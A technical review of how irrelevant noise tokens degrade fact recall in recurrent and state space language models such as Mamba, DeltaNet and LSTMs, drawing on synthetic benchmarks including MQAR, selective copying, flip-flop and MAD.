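# How noise tokens inserted among stored facts affect recall in recurrent and state space language models

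## How a recurrent model stores facts, and how an extra token disturbs them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Good predictions often depend on a fact from earlier in the text, such as a name or a price, so the model needs memory. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, keep a separate memory entry for every token. Recurrent models keep a memory of fixed size, called the recurrent state, and update it at each token. A state space model (SSM) is a recurrent model that updates this state by a linear rule. The best-known SSM for language is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023).

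A recurrent model has a fixed-size memory, so processing each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it. But all tokens share that memory, including the useless ones. Researchers study how this affects recall by inserting noise tokens, which are irrelevant to the answer, among stored facts and then asking the model for one of the facts. The simplest fact is a key-value pair, where the model must return the value when the key token appears again. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "Hakuna Matata" as an example. Once a text has contained the phrase, a second "Hakuna" is a key, and its value is "Matata".

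### A growing list or a single matrix

Attention, a transformer's core mechanism, computes a key vector k, a value vector v and a query vector q for each token, where a vector is a list of numbers. The names come from key-value pairs, but every token gets all three vectors, including noise tokens. The model appends k and v to a growing store. To read from the store, it multiplies the current query with each stored key to get a match score for each earlier token. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the model returns the weighted sum of the stored values.

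A noise token therefore adds an entry to the store without changing the others, though it can draw some weight away from the right entry. Gu and Dao write that attention is both effective and inefficient because it doesn't compress its context at all.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed what happens when one leaves out the softmax. The output becomes the sum of v_j (k_j · q) over all earlier tokens j, and the query can then move outside the sum. What stays inside is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens, and the model can build it up one token at a time:

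S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, with readout o_t = S_t q_t

S_t is the recurrent state after token t. The superscript T turns the column k_t into a row, so v_t k_t^T is a matrix of the products of each entry of v_t with each entry of k_t. The readout o_t is S_t times the current query. This additive rule is the core of linear attention, and Schlag and colleagues traced it to networks that Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s.

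Suppose that every key has length one and that the query equals the first key, k_1. The matrix then returns v_1, because k_1 · k_1 = 1, plus a term v_j (k_j · k_1) for every other token j. These extra terms vanish if all the other keys are perpendicular to k_1. But at most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so a state with 64-dimensional keys holds at most 64 pairs without error. Schlag and colleagues warn that a model may be over capacity once the sequence has more tokens than the keys have dimensions. Noise tokens use up this capacity as facts do, unless the model learns to write them with very small vectors.

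### Mamba's step size

The additive memory never forgets anything, and it has no separate control for keeping a token out. Mamba adds one. It splits its input into many channels, each of which carries one number per token, and for each channel it updates a small vector h:

h_t = exp(AΔ_t) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t. A is a negative number, learned in training and the same for every token (each entry of h has its own). The step size Δ_t is a positive number that the model computes for each token. B_t, also computed from the token, determines how the input spreads over the entries of h, and a matching vector C_t reads out the state. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, a benchmark of small synthetic tasks, liken B_t and C_t to keys and queries. The likeness is closest in the successor Mamba-2, which uses a single decay number a_t per block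 of the state, so its rule, S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + Δ_t x_t B_t^T, is the additive memory with a decay applied at each step.

The write term Δ_t B_t x_t is a simplification that You, Tang and colleagues (2024) use in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*. For A = −1, Gu and Dao's original formula has the factor 1 − exp(−Δ_t) instead of Δ_t. The original and simplified formulas give nearly the same write strength for small steps (0.00995 and 0.01 at Δ_t = 0.01), but not for large ones (0.993 and 5 at Δ_t = 5).

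One number thus does two jobs. With Δ near zero, exp(AΔ) is close to one and the write is close to nothing, so the state passes the token by unchanged. With a large Δ the old state all but disappears and the new token takes its place. Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest case (one entry per channel, A = −1, B = 1) the rule is the same as a classical gate:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. If g_t goes to zero for a noise token, the token leaves no trace, and Gu and Dao name fillers such as "um" as the sort of thing a model could filter out this way.

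So in principle a selective SSM could be immune to noise. In practice, the function that produces Δ never returns exactly zero, so every token disturbs the stored facts a little. The model also has to identify noise from the token and its near neighbours as the token arrives, before any question has shown which facts matter. It learns to do this only from its training text, so a token that was worth storing there will get a sizeable Δ in a test where it happens to be noise.

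### The delta rule and the short convolution

Schlag and colleagues proposed a different repair for the additive memory. Their update, known as the delta rule, first looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^T

The product S_{t-1} k_t is the old value stored under that key, and β_t is a write strength between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token. If the key has length one, β_t = 1 replaces the old value with exactly v_t, while β_t = 0 leaves the memory unchanged for any key. DeltaNet uses this rule. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a number α_t between 0 and 1, which lets the model fade everything in memory at once. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) cites earlier work in which the delta rule stores more than the additive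 rule in a state of the same size.

At position t, all these rules join a key and a value that both come from position t, but in text the key is one token and the value is the next. When the model reaches the "4" in a pair "A 4", it must join a key vector made from "A" with a value vector made from "4".

Most recurrent models handle this with a short convolution, a small learned filter, usually four tokens wide, that blends each position with the three before it. *From Markov to Laplace*, a 2025 paper on Mamba-2, describes how separate convolutions first collect local information for the input and for the vectors b and c (the B and C above), after which the model updates its state with a decay that depends on the input. The step size is also computed from the filtered signal, as You and colleagues point out, so how strongly a token enters the state depends on a window of a few tokens. Because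 of this blending, a noise token right next to a fact affects the vectors that the model computes for the fact.

### Decay

Given these rules, a noise token can harm recall in four ways: decay, interference, overwriting, and separation of a key from its value. These need different remedies, and a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

Decay shrinks everything in the state at each step. In Mamba, the share of a fact that survives is exp(A × the sum of all step sizes Δ since the fact arrived). If A = −1, one noise token with Δ = 0.01 leaves 99% of the fact, but 500 such tokens leave e^−5, about 0.7%. A single token with Δ = 5 leaves the same share because the sum is the same.

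The figure of 0.01 is plausible, since Gu and Dao start training their models with typical step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. They set A to −1, −2, −3 and so on for the successive entries of h. With Δ = 0.001 and A = −1, a fact keeps 61% of its size after 500 tokens. With Δ = 0.1 and the same A, it keeps only e^−5, or about 0.7%, after 50 tokens. The tenth entry of h, where A = −10, decays by that much over 50 tokens even with Δ = 0.01. Training changes all these values, but they show roughly how much retention can vary, and how some entries of a state can strongly favour recent tokens while others retain older ones for longer.

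Decay does harm because newer material enters the state at full size. If nothing else had entered, the readout could multiply the remainder by 148 and recover the fact, apart from rounding errors. The two cases above differ in how much noise they leave beside the fact. Suppose that the fact starts at strength 1 in the state and that each noise token brings an input of +1 or −1 at random. In the gate form of the rule, the single strong token leaves noise of size 0.993 beside a fact of size 0.0067, nearly 150 times as much. The inputs of the 500 weak tokens largely cancel and leave noise of a typical size of 0.07, about ten times the fact. Recall is still hard in the second case, but a model with many channels has a better chance of picking out the fact.

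### Interference

Interference is the error that other stored items add when the model reads one value from a shared state, and it can occur without decay. Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Memory by Design*, measure it as the change in the readout at one key when the model writes at another. They find that the ratio of this change to the change at the written key equals the overlap of the two keys (their dot product, for keys of length one) under both the additive rule and the delta rule.

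The overlap between two random keys of length one in 64 dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/8, the square root of 1/64. If a model stores one fact with the additive rule, without decay, and then reads 64 noise tokens, each with a random key, a value of length one and full write strength, each noise token adds an error of typical size 1/8 to the readout. The squares of independent errors add up, 64 × 1/64 = 1, so the total error is about as large as the stored value itself. If the model writes the noise tokens at a tenth of the strength, the total error also shrinks to a tenth, and it would take 6,400 noise tokens to produce the same error.

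*Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) reports the same growth in an older kind of memory, which binds each item to a random key and adds the results into vectors of fixed size. When between 1 and 100 photographs were stored and read back, the mean squared error per pixel rose linearly with the number of photographs. The paper's derivation predicts this, because the memory returns the stored item plus noise whose variance is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of redundant copies of each item.

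The model can still answer correctly when the error is as large as the signal, because it only needs to pick the candidate that best fits the readout, and an error spread over 64 dimensions points only slightly towards any one candidate. If the values are random, the right one scores about 1 against the noisy readout, while a typical wrong one scores about 0.18 above or below zero. Accuracy can therefore stay near perfect while the error builds up, then fall over a fairly narrow range of noise.

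The calculation also requires the noise tokens to differ from one another. If the same token appears 64 times with the same key and value, the errors under the additive rule add up to about eight times the stored value instead of cancelling. Under the delta rule with β = 1, only the first copy changes the state, because the memory then already returns the right value for that key. A single repeated blank is therefore potentially the worst noise for the additive rule and close to the mildest for the delta rule, at least until the model learns during training to suppress the blank.

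With 64 different noise tokens, the delta rule loses this advantage. Each full-strength write first removes whatever the memory returns for the noise key, including a little of the stored fact. On average, (1 − 1/64)^64 of the stored value survives, or about 37%, and the noise values add an error of about 0.8. Relative to the surviving value, that error is larger than under the additive rule. The delta rule has greater capacity, but this does not protect the fact from noise that the model writes at full strength. A small β for noise tokens therefore matters as much here as a small Δ does in Mamba.

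### Overwriting, and keys that lose their value

Overwriting happens when a noise token has the same key as a stored fact, or a very close one. The additive rule keeps both values and returns their sum. The delta rule replaces the old value whether the later text is a correction or a distraction, though only a correction should replace it. Mamba has a cruder version of the problem, since a token with a large Δ clears everything in its channel regardless of key.

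A distractor can overwrite most of a stored fact even if their keys aren't identical. Suppose a memory holds one fact, and a distractor arrives whose key has an overlap of 0.98 with the fact's key. After one full-strength delta-rule write, the readout for the fact's key is 0.98 times the distractor's value plus about 0.04 times the fact's own value (1 − 0.98²).

Dowling and colleagues tested small two-layer networks at this overlap. Each sequence stored a set of target keys, each with a near-twin, then wrote repeatedly to the targets, then up to 64 times to each twin, and finally tested recall of the targets. After 64 writes, the networks with additive rules and with the delta rule had fallen to near-zero accuracy. The Bayesian Layer, the researchers' own design, scored 65.0%. It keeps a second matrix that records how much evidence the memory already has in each direction, and it writes less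 where there is a lot. A variant that needs less computation and tracks each coordinate separately scored 33.9%. These conditions were harsher than any the networks had met in training, and the researchers supplied the key vectors directly, so no network could learn to move the twins apart. A language model computes its own keys and may well avoid overlaps of 0.98 for tokens it needs to distinguish, but only tests on trained models can show how often it fails to do so.

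Noise tokens between a key and its value can prevent recall without damaging the state. The short convolution may not reach across the gap, and then the model never forms the pair. A filter four tokens wide covers both key and value when one or two noise tokens lie between them, but not when there are three. Higher layers can bridge the gap in principle, because their input already contains information carried forward by the layers below, but the model has to learn to do this and doesn't learn it from examples without noise. A larger state helps with interference but not with this failure.

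### Multi-query associative recall

Most of the controlled experiments start from a synthetic test called multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which Arora and colleagues devised because an older test was too easy. In the older test, the model sees a list of pairs and then a single key. *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) gives the example "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a", where the answer is 5. Gated convolutions, an alternative to attention that combines fixed filters with multiplication, could solve this test perfectly but lagged behind attention on real text. Arora and colleagues found that, on average, 82% of the lag came from word pairs that had already occurred in the same passage, although these made up only 6.4% of the tokens.

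They attribute the mismatch to three features of real text that MQAR shares: many recalls in one passage, varying positions, and a large vocabulary. At every position in MQAR, the model must check whether the current token has occurred before and, if so, return the token that followed it. Given the pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 and then the keys A, C, F, E, B, the right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens and the sequences are 64 to 512 tokens long. Two-layer attention models solved the task at every length with a width of 64 numbers per token. Gated convolutions didn't exceed 90% accuracy unless their width was at least the length of the sequence.

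In the standard MQAR layout, as You and colleagues describe it, all the key-value pairs come first, the keys reappear at random later positions, and random tokens fill the remaining places. Standard MQAR is therefore already a mild noise test. Because the noise comes only after the facts, it can cause decay and interference but can't separate a key from its value.

### Choices in a noise test

Anyone adding more noise has to choose which tokens to use. Tokens from a separate vocabulary are the easiest for the model to handle, since it can learn to give each one a small step size based on the token alone. If noise and facts share a vocabulary, the model has to use context to tell them apart. Look-alike distractors, which have the form of a stored fact or reuse its key, can cause the model to overwrite that fact. Filler, a long stretch of irrelevant text between the fact and the question, mostly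 tests decay and interference. It is the closest of these to the noise a deployed model has to process in a long document.

Position matters because noise after the pairs acts on facts the state already holds, while noise inside a pair can prevent the model from storing that fact. The amount of noise is hard to vary without changing something else. In a context of fixed length, more noise leaves room for fewer facts. If 30% of a 128-token context is noise, about 45 pairs fit instead of 64, and the lighter load may hide part of the damage. If researchers keep the number of facts and let the context grow, they change the distance to the question and may take the model beyond the lengths it was trained on.

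Training may matter most. You et al. trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on the standard layout, where it reached 99.72% accuracy on fresh examples. Its accuracy fell to 15.44% when they moved the pairs to the end of the sequence, and to 22.37% when they scattered the pairs throughout. The same architecture trained on scattered pairs scored between 78% and 91% on all three layouts, so a state of that size could evidently hold most of the facts. The first model had learned to rely on the pairs' positions. Most noise tests shift the facts around, so a low score can reflect this reliance on position rather than a failure of memory.

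For recall of a pairing, one divided by the number of values in the sequence is a fairer baseline than the accuracy of guessing among all possible answers. With 8,192 possible answers, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.01%. But if the sequence holds only four pairs, a model that remembers the four values and not which key each belongs to will score 25%. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Zuhri and colleagues count a recall sequence as correct only if all its answers are right. With 32 questions per sequence, a model that gets 97% of single answers right would score about 38% if its errors were independent.

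## Copying data scattered among blank tokens

Researchers tested recurrent networks with noise long before they built language models from state space layers. The oldest tests required a network to hold only one bit, but they still matter because they show two ways a memory can survive noise. A network can restore its state after noise disturbs it, or it can keep the noise out of its state.

### Holding one bit, 1994 and 1997

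In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) had a recurrent network assign each sequence of numbers to one of two classes. Only the first few numbers determined the class. The rest were random values around zero, which entered through the same input and could erase what the network had stored.

A single unit can pass this test. Its state a follows the rule

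a_t = w tanh(a_{t-1}) + u_t

where u_t is the input, w is a learned weight and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If w is greater than 1, the state has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, and its sign stores the bit. Bengio and colleagues showed that inputs below a certain size can't flip the sign, however long they go on, and that this limit rises with w. From the formula, the limit comes to about 0.08 for w = 1.25 and about 0.53 for w = 2.

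The difficulty was training the unit. Gradient descent, the usual training method, relies on how much a small change at an early step would alter the final error. Near a resting value, each step multiplies the effect of that change by a factor below one, which also suppresses noise. With w = 1.25 the factor is about 0.62, so less than a ten-thousandth of the effect remains after 20 steps. With w = 2 the unit resists noise better, but the factor is about 0.17, so the training signal fades much faster. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that, in networks that store bits at stable points, either noise can dislodge the bit or the training signal shrinks exponentially with distance in time.

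Their experiments agree, though one is hard to interpret. They set w to 1.25, trained only the early inputs, and found that training rarely succeeded on long sequences. The noise had a variance of 0.2, so a typical value was about 0.45, far above the limit of 0.08 for that w. The noise probably erased the bit on many long sequences regardless of training. Another comparison avoids this problem because the noise stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 and w could adapt, and a w of 1.5 is enough to withstand noise of that size. Standard gradient training still got worse as the sequences grew. Simulated annealing, a search by random changes that needs no gradient, did well but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

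The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, uses an input gate to keep noise out of its memory cells. The cells carry their content forward unchanged, so neither the stored value nor the training signal fades inside a cell. At each step, the network computes the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the new input before it reaches the cell.

The LSTM's inventors tested it with distractor symbols. In the hardest version, the network read a start symbol, then x or y, then a long random string of distractors and an end symbol, and then had to output the same x or y. The LSTM managed this across gaps of at least 1,000 steps, while older training methods for recurrent networks failed at gaps of 10. In easier versions with a gap of 100 steps, it needed about 5,000 training sequences when the distractors always came in the same order and about 5,700 when the order was random,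 so predictable noise helped only a little. The LSTM learned more slowly when each distractor symbol appeared more often.

All these tests involve one bit that arrives near the start. The LSTM's inventors also found that guessing the weights at random quickly solved several test problems of the time, including one from Bengio and colleagues, so solving such a problem is weak evidence that a training method works.

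### Ten symbols at random places

In *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017) used a denoising task that requires more storage. Ten data symbols sit at random places in a sequence of 200, and the same noise symbol fills the rest. After a marker, the network must output the data symbols in order. They also ran the same networks on the older copying task, where the ten data symbols come first and a delay of 200 steps follows.

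A unitary network, which rotates its state at each step without shrinking it, solved copying within a few hundred training steps but made no progress on denoising. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, got stuck on copying but solved denoising. The researchers' design, which adds the GRU's gates to a rotating state, solved both. The LSTM also got stuck on copying, and it learned denoising more slowly than the other two gated networks and performed worse in the end.

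Jing and colleagues argue that the unitary network fails because it can't forget. It chooses each rotation without regard to its current state, so it can't cancel an earlier one, and useless information builds up in its memory. Gu and Dao later suggested instead that such networks fail because they apply the same rotation at every step, whatever the token is.

Jing and colleagues also examined the gates during a related task, in which networks had to count unmatched parentheses among noise characters. When a noise character arrived, nearly all of the update gates in the GRU and the new design rose close to one, which in their equations means that the network keeps its old state and takes in almost no new input. *Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation* (2022) reused the denoising task to compare a later network of this type with the earlier ones.

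### Why random gaps defeat a fixed filter

Gu and Dao used a longer version of the denoising task under the name selective copying. Their sequences have 4,096 tokens, of which the model must memorise 16, and blanks fill more than 99% of each sequence. The vocabulary has 16 tokens, including the blank. Two later suites of small tests, MAD and Tasklets, reuse the task.

A model can copy tokens at a fixed delay without taking their content into account. If the delay is always seven positions, a filter that returns the input from seven positions earlier gets every answer right. When the gaps between data tokens are random, no single delay works. For example, if the inputs are "a _ _ b _ c" and "_ a b _ _ c" and the answers are due at positions 7, 8 and 9, the b has to move four positions in the first sequence and five in the second. A filter that adds the inputs from four and five positions back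 also fails, because at position 7 of the second sequence it returns a mixture of a and b.

The SSMs before Mamba have this limitation too. They use the same decay and write rule at every token, which makes them equivalent to a fixed filter. Gu and Dao compared such layers with their selective layer in two-layer models with a width of 64, trained for 400,000 steps. In the results below, S4 is an SSM with a fixed update, Hyena is a long convolution with fixed weights, and S6 is the selective SSM inside Mamba. The H3 and Mamba designs surround the layer with gates that multiply numbers at the same position.

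| Surrounding design | Inner layer | Update depends on the token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | S4 | No | 18.3% |
| No gates | S6 | Yes | 97.0% |
| H3 | Hyena | No | 30.1% |
| H3 | S4 | No | 57.0% |
| H3 | S6 | Yes | 99.7% |
| Mamba | Hyena | No | 28.4% |
| Mamba | S4 | No | 56.4% |
| Mamba | S6 | Yes | 99.8% |

Guessing among 15 data symbols would give about 7% accuracy. The effect of the input-dependent update is clearest in the two models without gates, where it alone raises accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. Small differences between the highest accuracies may matter more than they seem to. If the figures count single tokens and the errors are independent, a model with 97.0% accuracy copies about 61% of sequences without a mistake, while one with 99.8% copies about 97%.

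The surrounding gates help S4, but not enough to solve the task. Gu and Dao explain that these gates act on one position at a time, so they can't change the spacing between data tokens. They add that even masking out the blanks wouldn't help, because a blank can already be thought of as a token whose vector is zero. Blanks can therefore harm S4 without writing anything into its state, because its fixed update changes the stored data by the same factor at every position, including the blank ones.

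### A short sequence, step by step

A toy memory that holds one number and uses the gate form from the previous section, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, shows the difference. Data tokens are worth +1 or −1, and blanks are worth 0. In the first case, g is 0.5 at every token. The input "+ + _" leaves h = 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, and the input "− _ +" leaves h = −0.125 + 0.5 = 0.375. The correct outputs are "+ +" and "− +", but no readout can produce both from the same state. A real S4 layer avoids this exact clash because it holds many numbers that decay at different rates, but its readout still has to separate the effect of the gaps from the data.

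Now let the step size depend on the token, with Δ = 0.693 for data (which makes g = 0.5) and Δ = 0.001 for blanks. These values are for illustration and don't come from a trained model. For the input "+ _ _ − _ +", the memory goes through these states:

| Token | Step size Δ | Old state kept | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.693 | 50% | 0.5000 |
| blank | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.4995 |
| blank | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.4990 |
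| − | 0.693 | 50% | −0.2505 |
| blank | 0.001 | 99.9% | −0.2502 |
| + | 0.693 | 50% | 0.3749 |

Without any blanks, "+ − +" would leave 0.375, almost the same number. The state now depends on the order of the data and hardly at all on the blanks. Working backwards recovers the data. The final state is positive, so the last symbol was +. Undoing that write gives about −0.25, so the symbol before it was −. Undoing the − gives about 0.5, so the first symbol was +.

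With a step size of 0.001 and A = −1, the roughly 4,080 blanks in Gu and Dao's sequences would leave only 1.7% of a stored value. To lose no more than 1%, the step size on blanks must be about 0.0000025, some 400 times below the low end of the range in which Gu and Dao start training. To make up that difference, training only has to lower the input to Mamba's formula for the step size, Δ, by about 6, because the formula is nearly exponential for small values. Gu and Dao also designed the calculation with this task in mind. In its basic form, the layer computes one number from the token and uses it in all channels, because every channel should ignore a token that is pure noise.

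Two proofs also show that suitable weights exist. Nishikawa and Suzuki proved that a model built on an SSM can solve selective copying with probability arbitrarily close to one. They needed an assumption that plain copying doesn't require, because blanks in the input make it easier for the same short run of data symbols to appear twice. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a model with one Mamba layer and one attention layer that solves the task for every input. Neither proof shows that training would find such weights, so the accuracies above are better evidence of what training can achieve.

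### When noise and data share their symbols

Selective copying makes noise unusually easy to recognise because one symbol is always noise and fills nearly every position during training. The model never encounters an unfamiliar noise token, or a token that should be stored in one position but ignored in another.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduces a flip-flop language made of instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after "w" (write) is the one to remember, the bit after "i" (ignore) is noise, and the bit after "r" (read) must equal the last written bit. After "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", the correct continuation is 0. Stored bits and noise bits use the same two symbols, so unlike in selective copying, a model must look at the instruction before a bit to decide whether to store it. The model must also replace the old value after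 each new write, which selective copying never requires.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 512-token sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% were "write". They tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore" instructions and long gaps between writes, and on dense sequences, with 10% "ignore" instructions. Across 100 training runs, a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either test. The sparse test contains 353,875 reads, so the LSTM's error rate on sparse sequences is probably below about 1 in 100,000.

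The study's standard transformer did worse than the LSTM, although it was far larger, at 19 million parameters, and was trained on 20 times as many sequences. It made no errors on new sequences from the training distribution, but it made scattered errors on the sparse and dense ones, and the error rate varied greatly between training runs. Pretrained transformers with up to 20 billion parameters also became less accurate as sequences got longer on an English version of the task, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit.

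One likely cause is that the softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so a long run of ignored tokens can draw weight away from the last write. This doesn't explain the errors on dense sequences, where the last write is usually close. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention can also concentrate on the wrong position because of how the model encodes order, but they call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

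The gap between the two designs depends partly on the training data. When Liu and colleagues included sparse and dense sequences in training, the transformer's errors fell sharply, and 6 of 25 runs had none. Penalties that push attention onto fewer tokens cut errors by about a factor of ten. Across more than 10,000 trained transformers, only broader training data came close to removing the errors reliably, and the LSTM didn't need it.

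Gu and Dao found a similar advantage for Mamba in a test called induction heads, where a model must return the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. Mamba scored perfectly at every length. The best attention model scored 99.6% at 512 tokens, 67.6% at 1,024 and 7.8% at 16,384, which is close to the 6% expected from guessing.

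Recurrent models have an advantage in both tests because they have so little to store. A single bit or token can occupy the whole state, and the model can protect it by closing a gate, while attention has to pick out one entry from a store that keeps growing. The LSTM's perfect score doesn't guarantee that Mamba would do as well. An LSTM computes its gates from its previous state as well as from the new token, whereas a Mamba layer computes Δ only from its input at the token and the few positions before it. That window includes the "w" or "i" before a bit, so Mamba should be able to handle the flip-flop language. Noise that a model can recognise only from more distant text would be harder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent models may fail over extremely long gaps.

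Selective copying requires more storage than the flip-flop language, but still only a small amount. Sixteen symbols with 15 possibilities each carry at most 63 bits, and each layer of Gu and Dao's small Mamba model has 128 channels with several numbers in each. In MQAR, 64 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens carry several hundred bits in the values alone. Copying data in order also doesn't require matching a question against stored keys, so the model can't confuse facts with similar keys. A model that filters out every blank may therefore still return the wrong value when it has to look one up by key.

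## Recalling pairs when noise tokens separate them

Selective copying scatters noise among the data without requiring lookup by key. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, combined this noise with the lookup required by standard MQAR, which keeps its pairs together. They call the task noisy in-context recall. It belongs to MAD, a suite of six small tasks that need only minutes of training and are meant to show whether a new layer design is worth using in a full language model. To check this, Poli and colleagues also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs with higher average MAD scores tended to predict text better, and this correlation was stronger within a family of designs than across families.

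### Noise between pairs

A sequence in the task looks like "a b h d e f g i a b f g". Here a, d and f are keys, b, e and g are values, and h and i are noise. When a and f appear again, the model must predict b and g. The first appearance of a key doesn't count, because the model hasn't yet seen which value follows it.

In the baseline version, each sequence has 128 tokens, 20% of them noise. There are eight possible keys, eight values and 16 noise tokens, with no overlap between the three groups. The pairing of keys and values changes from one sequence to the next, and the training set has 12,800 sequences. Poli and colleagues then made the task harder one factor at a time. They raised the noise share to 40%, 60% and 80%, lengthened the sequences to as many as 1,024 tokens, enlarged the vocabulary of keys and values to as many as 128 tokens, and cut the training set to as few as 800 sequences.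 Every design without attention layers had the same total state size, 4,096 numbers.

The baseline requires little memory. Eight values with eight possibilities each carry 24 bits in total, and the facts repeat often. If the keys appear at random, each one returns about every 20 tokens, with about four noise tokens in between. Raising the noise share to 80% lengthens the interval to about 80 tokens, of which 64 are noise. This is a harder test, though the model still has to hold at most eight facts. Guessing among the values would give 12.5% accuracy.

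*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* reports MAD scores for plain and noisy recall. Gated linear attention (GLA) adds a token-dependent decay to the additive memory. Multihead Hyena arranges Hyena's state into larger blocks.

| Layer | Plain recall | Noisy recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| Multihead Hyena | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GLA | 80.8% | 81.6% |

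The choice of layer changes the score by almost 20 points, while noise changes it by at most three. GLA scores 0.8 points higher with noise, but that difference is too small to mean much.

These scores are averages over each task's settings, so they could hide a collapse at high noise. Noisy recall has 14 settings, and only three have more than 20% noise. If all 14 count equally, a design could fail completely at 80% noise and lower its average by only about seven points. Multihead Hyena's average of 98.6% requires at least 80% accuracy in its worst setting, so its recall can't have collapsed under heavy noise. The averages of Hyena and GLA are low enough to allow a collapse, but those two scored about as low without noise.

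Multihead Hyena does well at recall even though random gaps defeated fixed filters at selective copying. Distance matters less in recall because the model finds the answer by matching keys. Multihead Hyena also computes the vectors it stores from the tokens themselves, so it can learn to make those vectors nearly zero for noise. A filter that fades slowly enough will then keep the pairs.

More recent work on MAD's tasks also gives little reason to attribute recall failures to noise. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) tests single-layer models in which small blocks of the state, or a window of past states, influence the next state. With blocks or windows of moderate size, the models solved noisy recall. The diagonal version, in which every number in the state evolves separately, failed it. That version also failed plain recall, with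 an accuracy of about 78%, so it evidently had trouble with recall itself. Blocks of two numbers were enough to raise plain recall to 100%, and Mamba-2 and DeltaNet also scored 100%.

Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *B'MOJO*, found hardly any difference between designs on noisy MQAR, either in two-layer models or in models with around 130 million parameters. Mamba scored 99.99% at the smaller size and 100% at the larger one, and every attention model, hybrid and B'MOJO variant scored at least 99.92%. On fuzzy recall, where keys and values can span several tokens, the two-layer models ranged from 49% to 98%. The designs also differed on plain MQAR with up to 24 pairs, where Mamba's accuracy depended heavily on its state size. The noisy version probably demanded too little memory to reveal any weakness.

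B'MOJO combines a Mamba-like state with attention over recent tokens and a store of selected older ones. It selects tokens that were hard to predict, on the theory that these are worth keeping. Random noise is also hard to predict, so this rule could fill the store with noise unless the layers below have learned to represent noise tokens similarly. The scores are too close to 100% to show whether that happens.

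### Noise inside pairs

In Tasklets, Zuhri and colleagues changed the task so that noise tokens can also fall between a key and its value, as in "4 n 6 n 7 2", where n stands for any noise token and the pairs are 4–6 and 7–2. They compared 24 designs with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters each, trained on 100,000 sequences and tested on 3,000. Each sequence has a 128-token context, in which a token is noise with probability 0.3, followed by 32 questions.

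The model must hold more facts than in MAD's baseline, because the context fits about 45 pairs and the vocabulary is much larger, at 292 tokens. The scoring is also far stricter, since one wrong answer out of 32 makes the whole sequence wrong. Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved at 90% accuracy, which requires the model to get 99.7% of individual answers right if errors are independent.

Other recall studies, such as *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), score each answer separately. Under the Tasklets rule, GLA's per-answer accuracy of 81.6% would fall to about 0.15%, and Multihead Hyena's 98.6% would fall to about 64%.

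Softmax attention did best on recall in Tasklets, with some of the delta-rule models close behind. Most of the diagonal models, a family that includes Mamba and Mamba-2, did poorly, and so did the LSTM and the GRU. This ranking covers plain, noisy and fuzzy recall together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Subtracting noisy from plain accuracy wouldn't isolate it either, because the plain context holds more pairs.

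The LSTM's small size may explain much of its poor result. The LSTM in Tasklets has 64 units per layer, whereas a DeltaNet layer holds a state of 2,048 numbers (two 32 by 32 matrices). In the 2026 study of state mixing, where hidden sizes went up to 6,144, an LSTM scored 100% on plain recall.

### How far a four-token filter reaches

Noise between a key and its value, unlike noise between pairs, requires the model to carry the key forward until the value arrives. A four-token short convolution can do this only if no more than two noise tokens separate the key from its value. If noise falls independently at each position with probability 0.3, then 70% of pairs have no noise inside, 21% have one noise token, 6.3% have two, and 2.7% have three or more.

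The Tasklets scoring rule magnifies this 2.7% loss. The chance that all 32 queried pairs stay within the filter's reach is 0.973 to the power of 32, or about 42%. Apart from lucky guesses, a one-layer model with only this filter to join keys with values would score about 42%, even if its memory were perfect.

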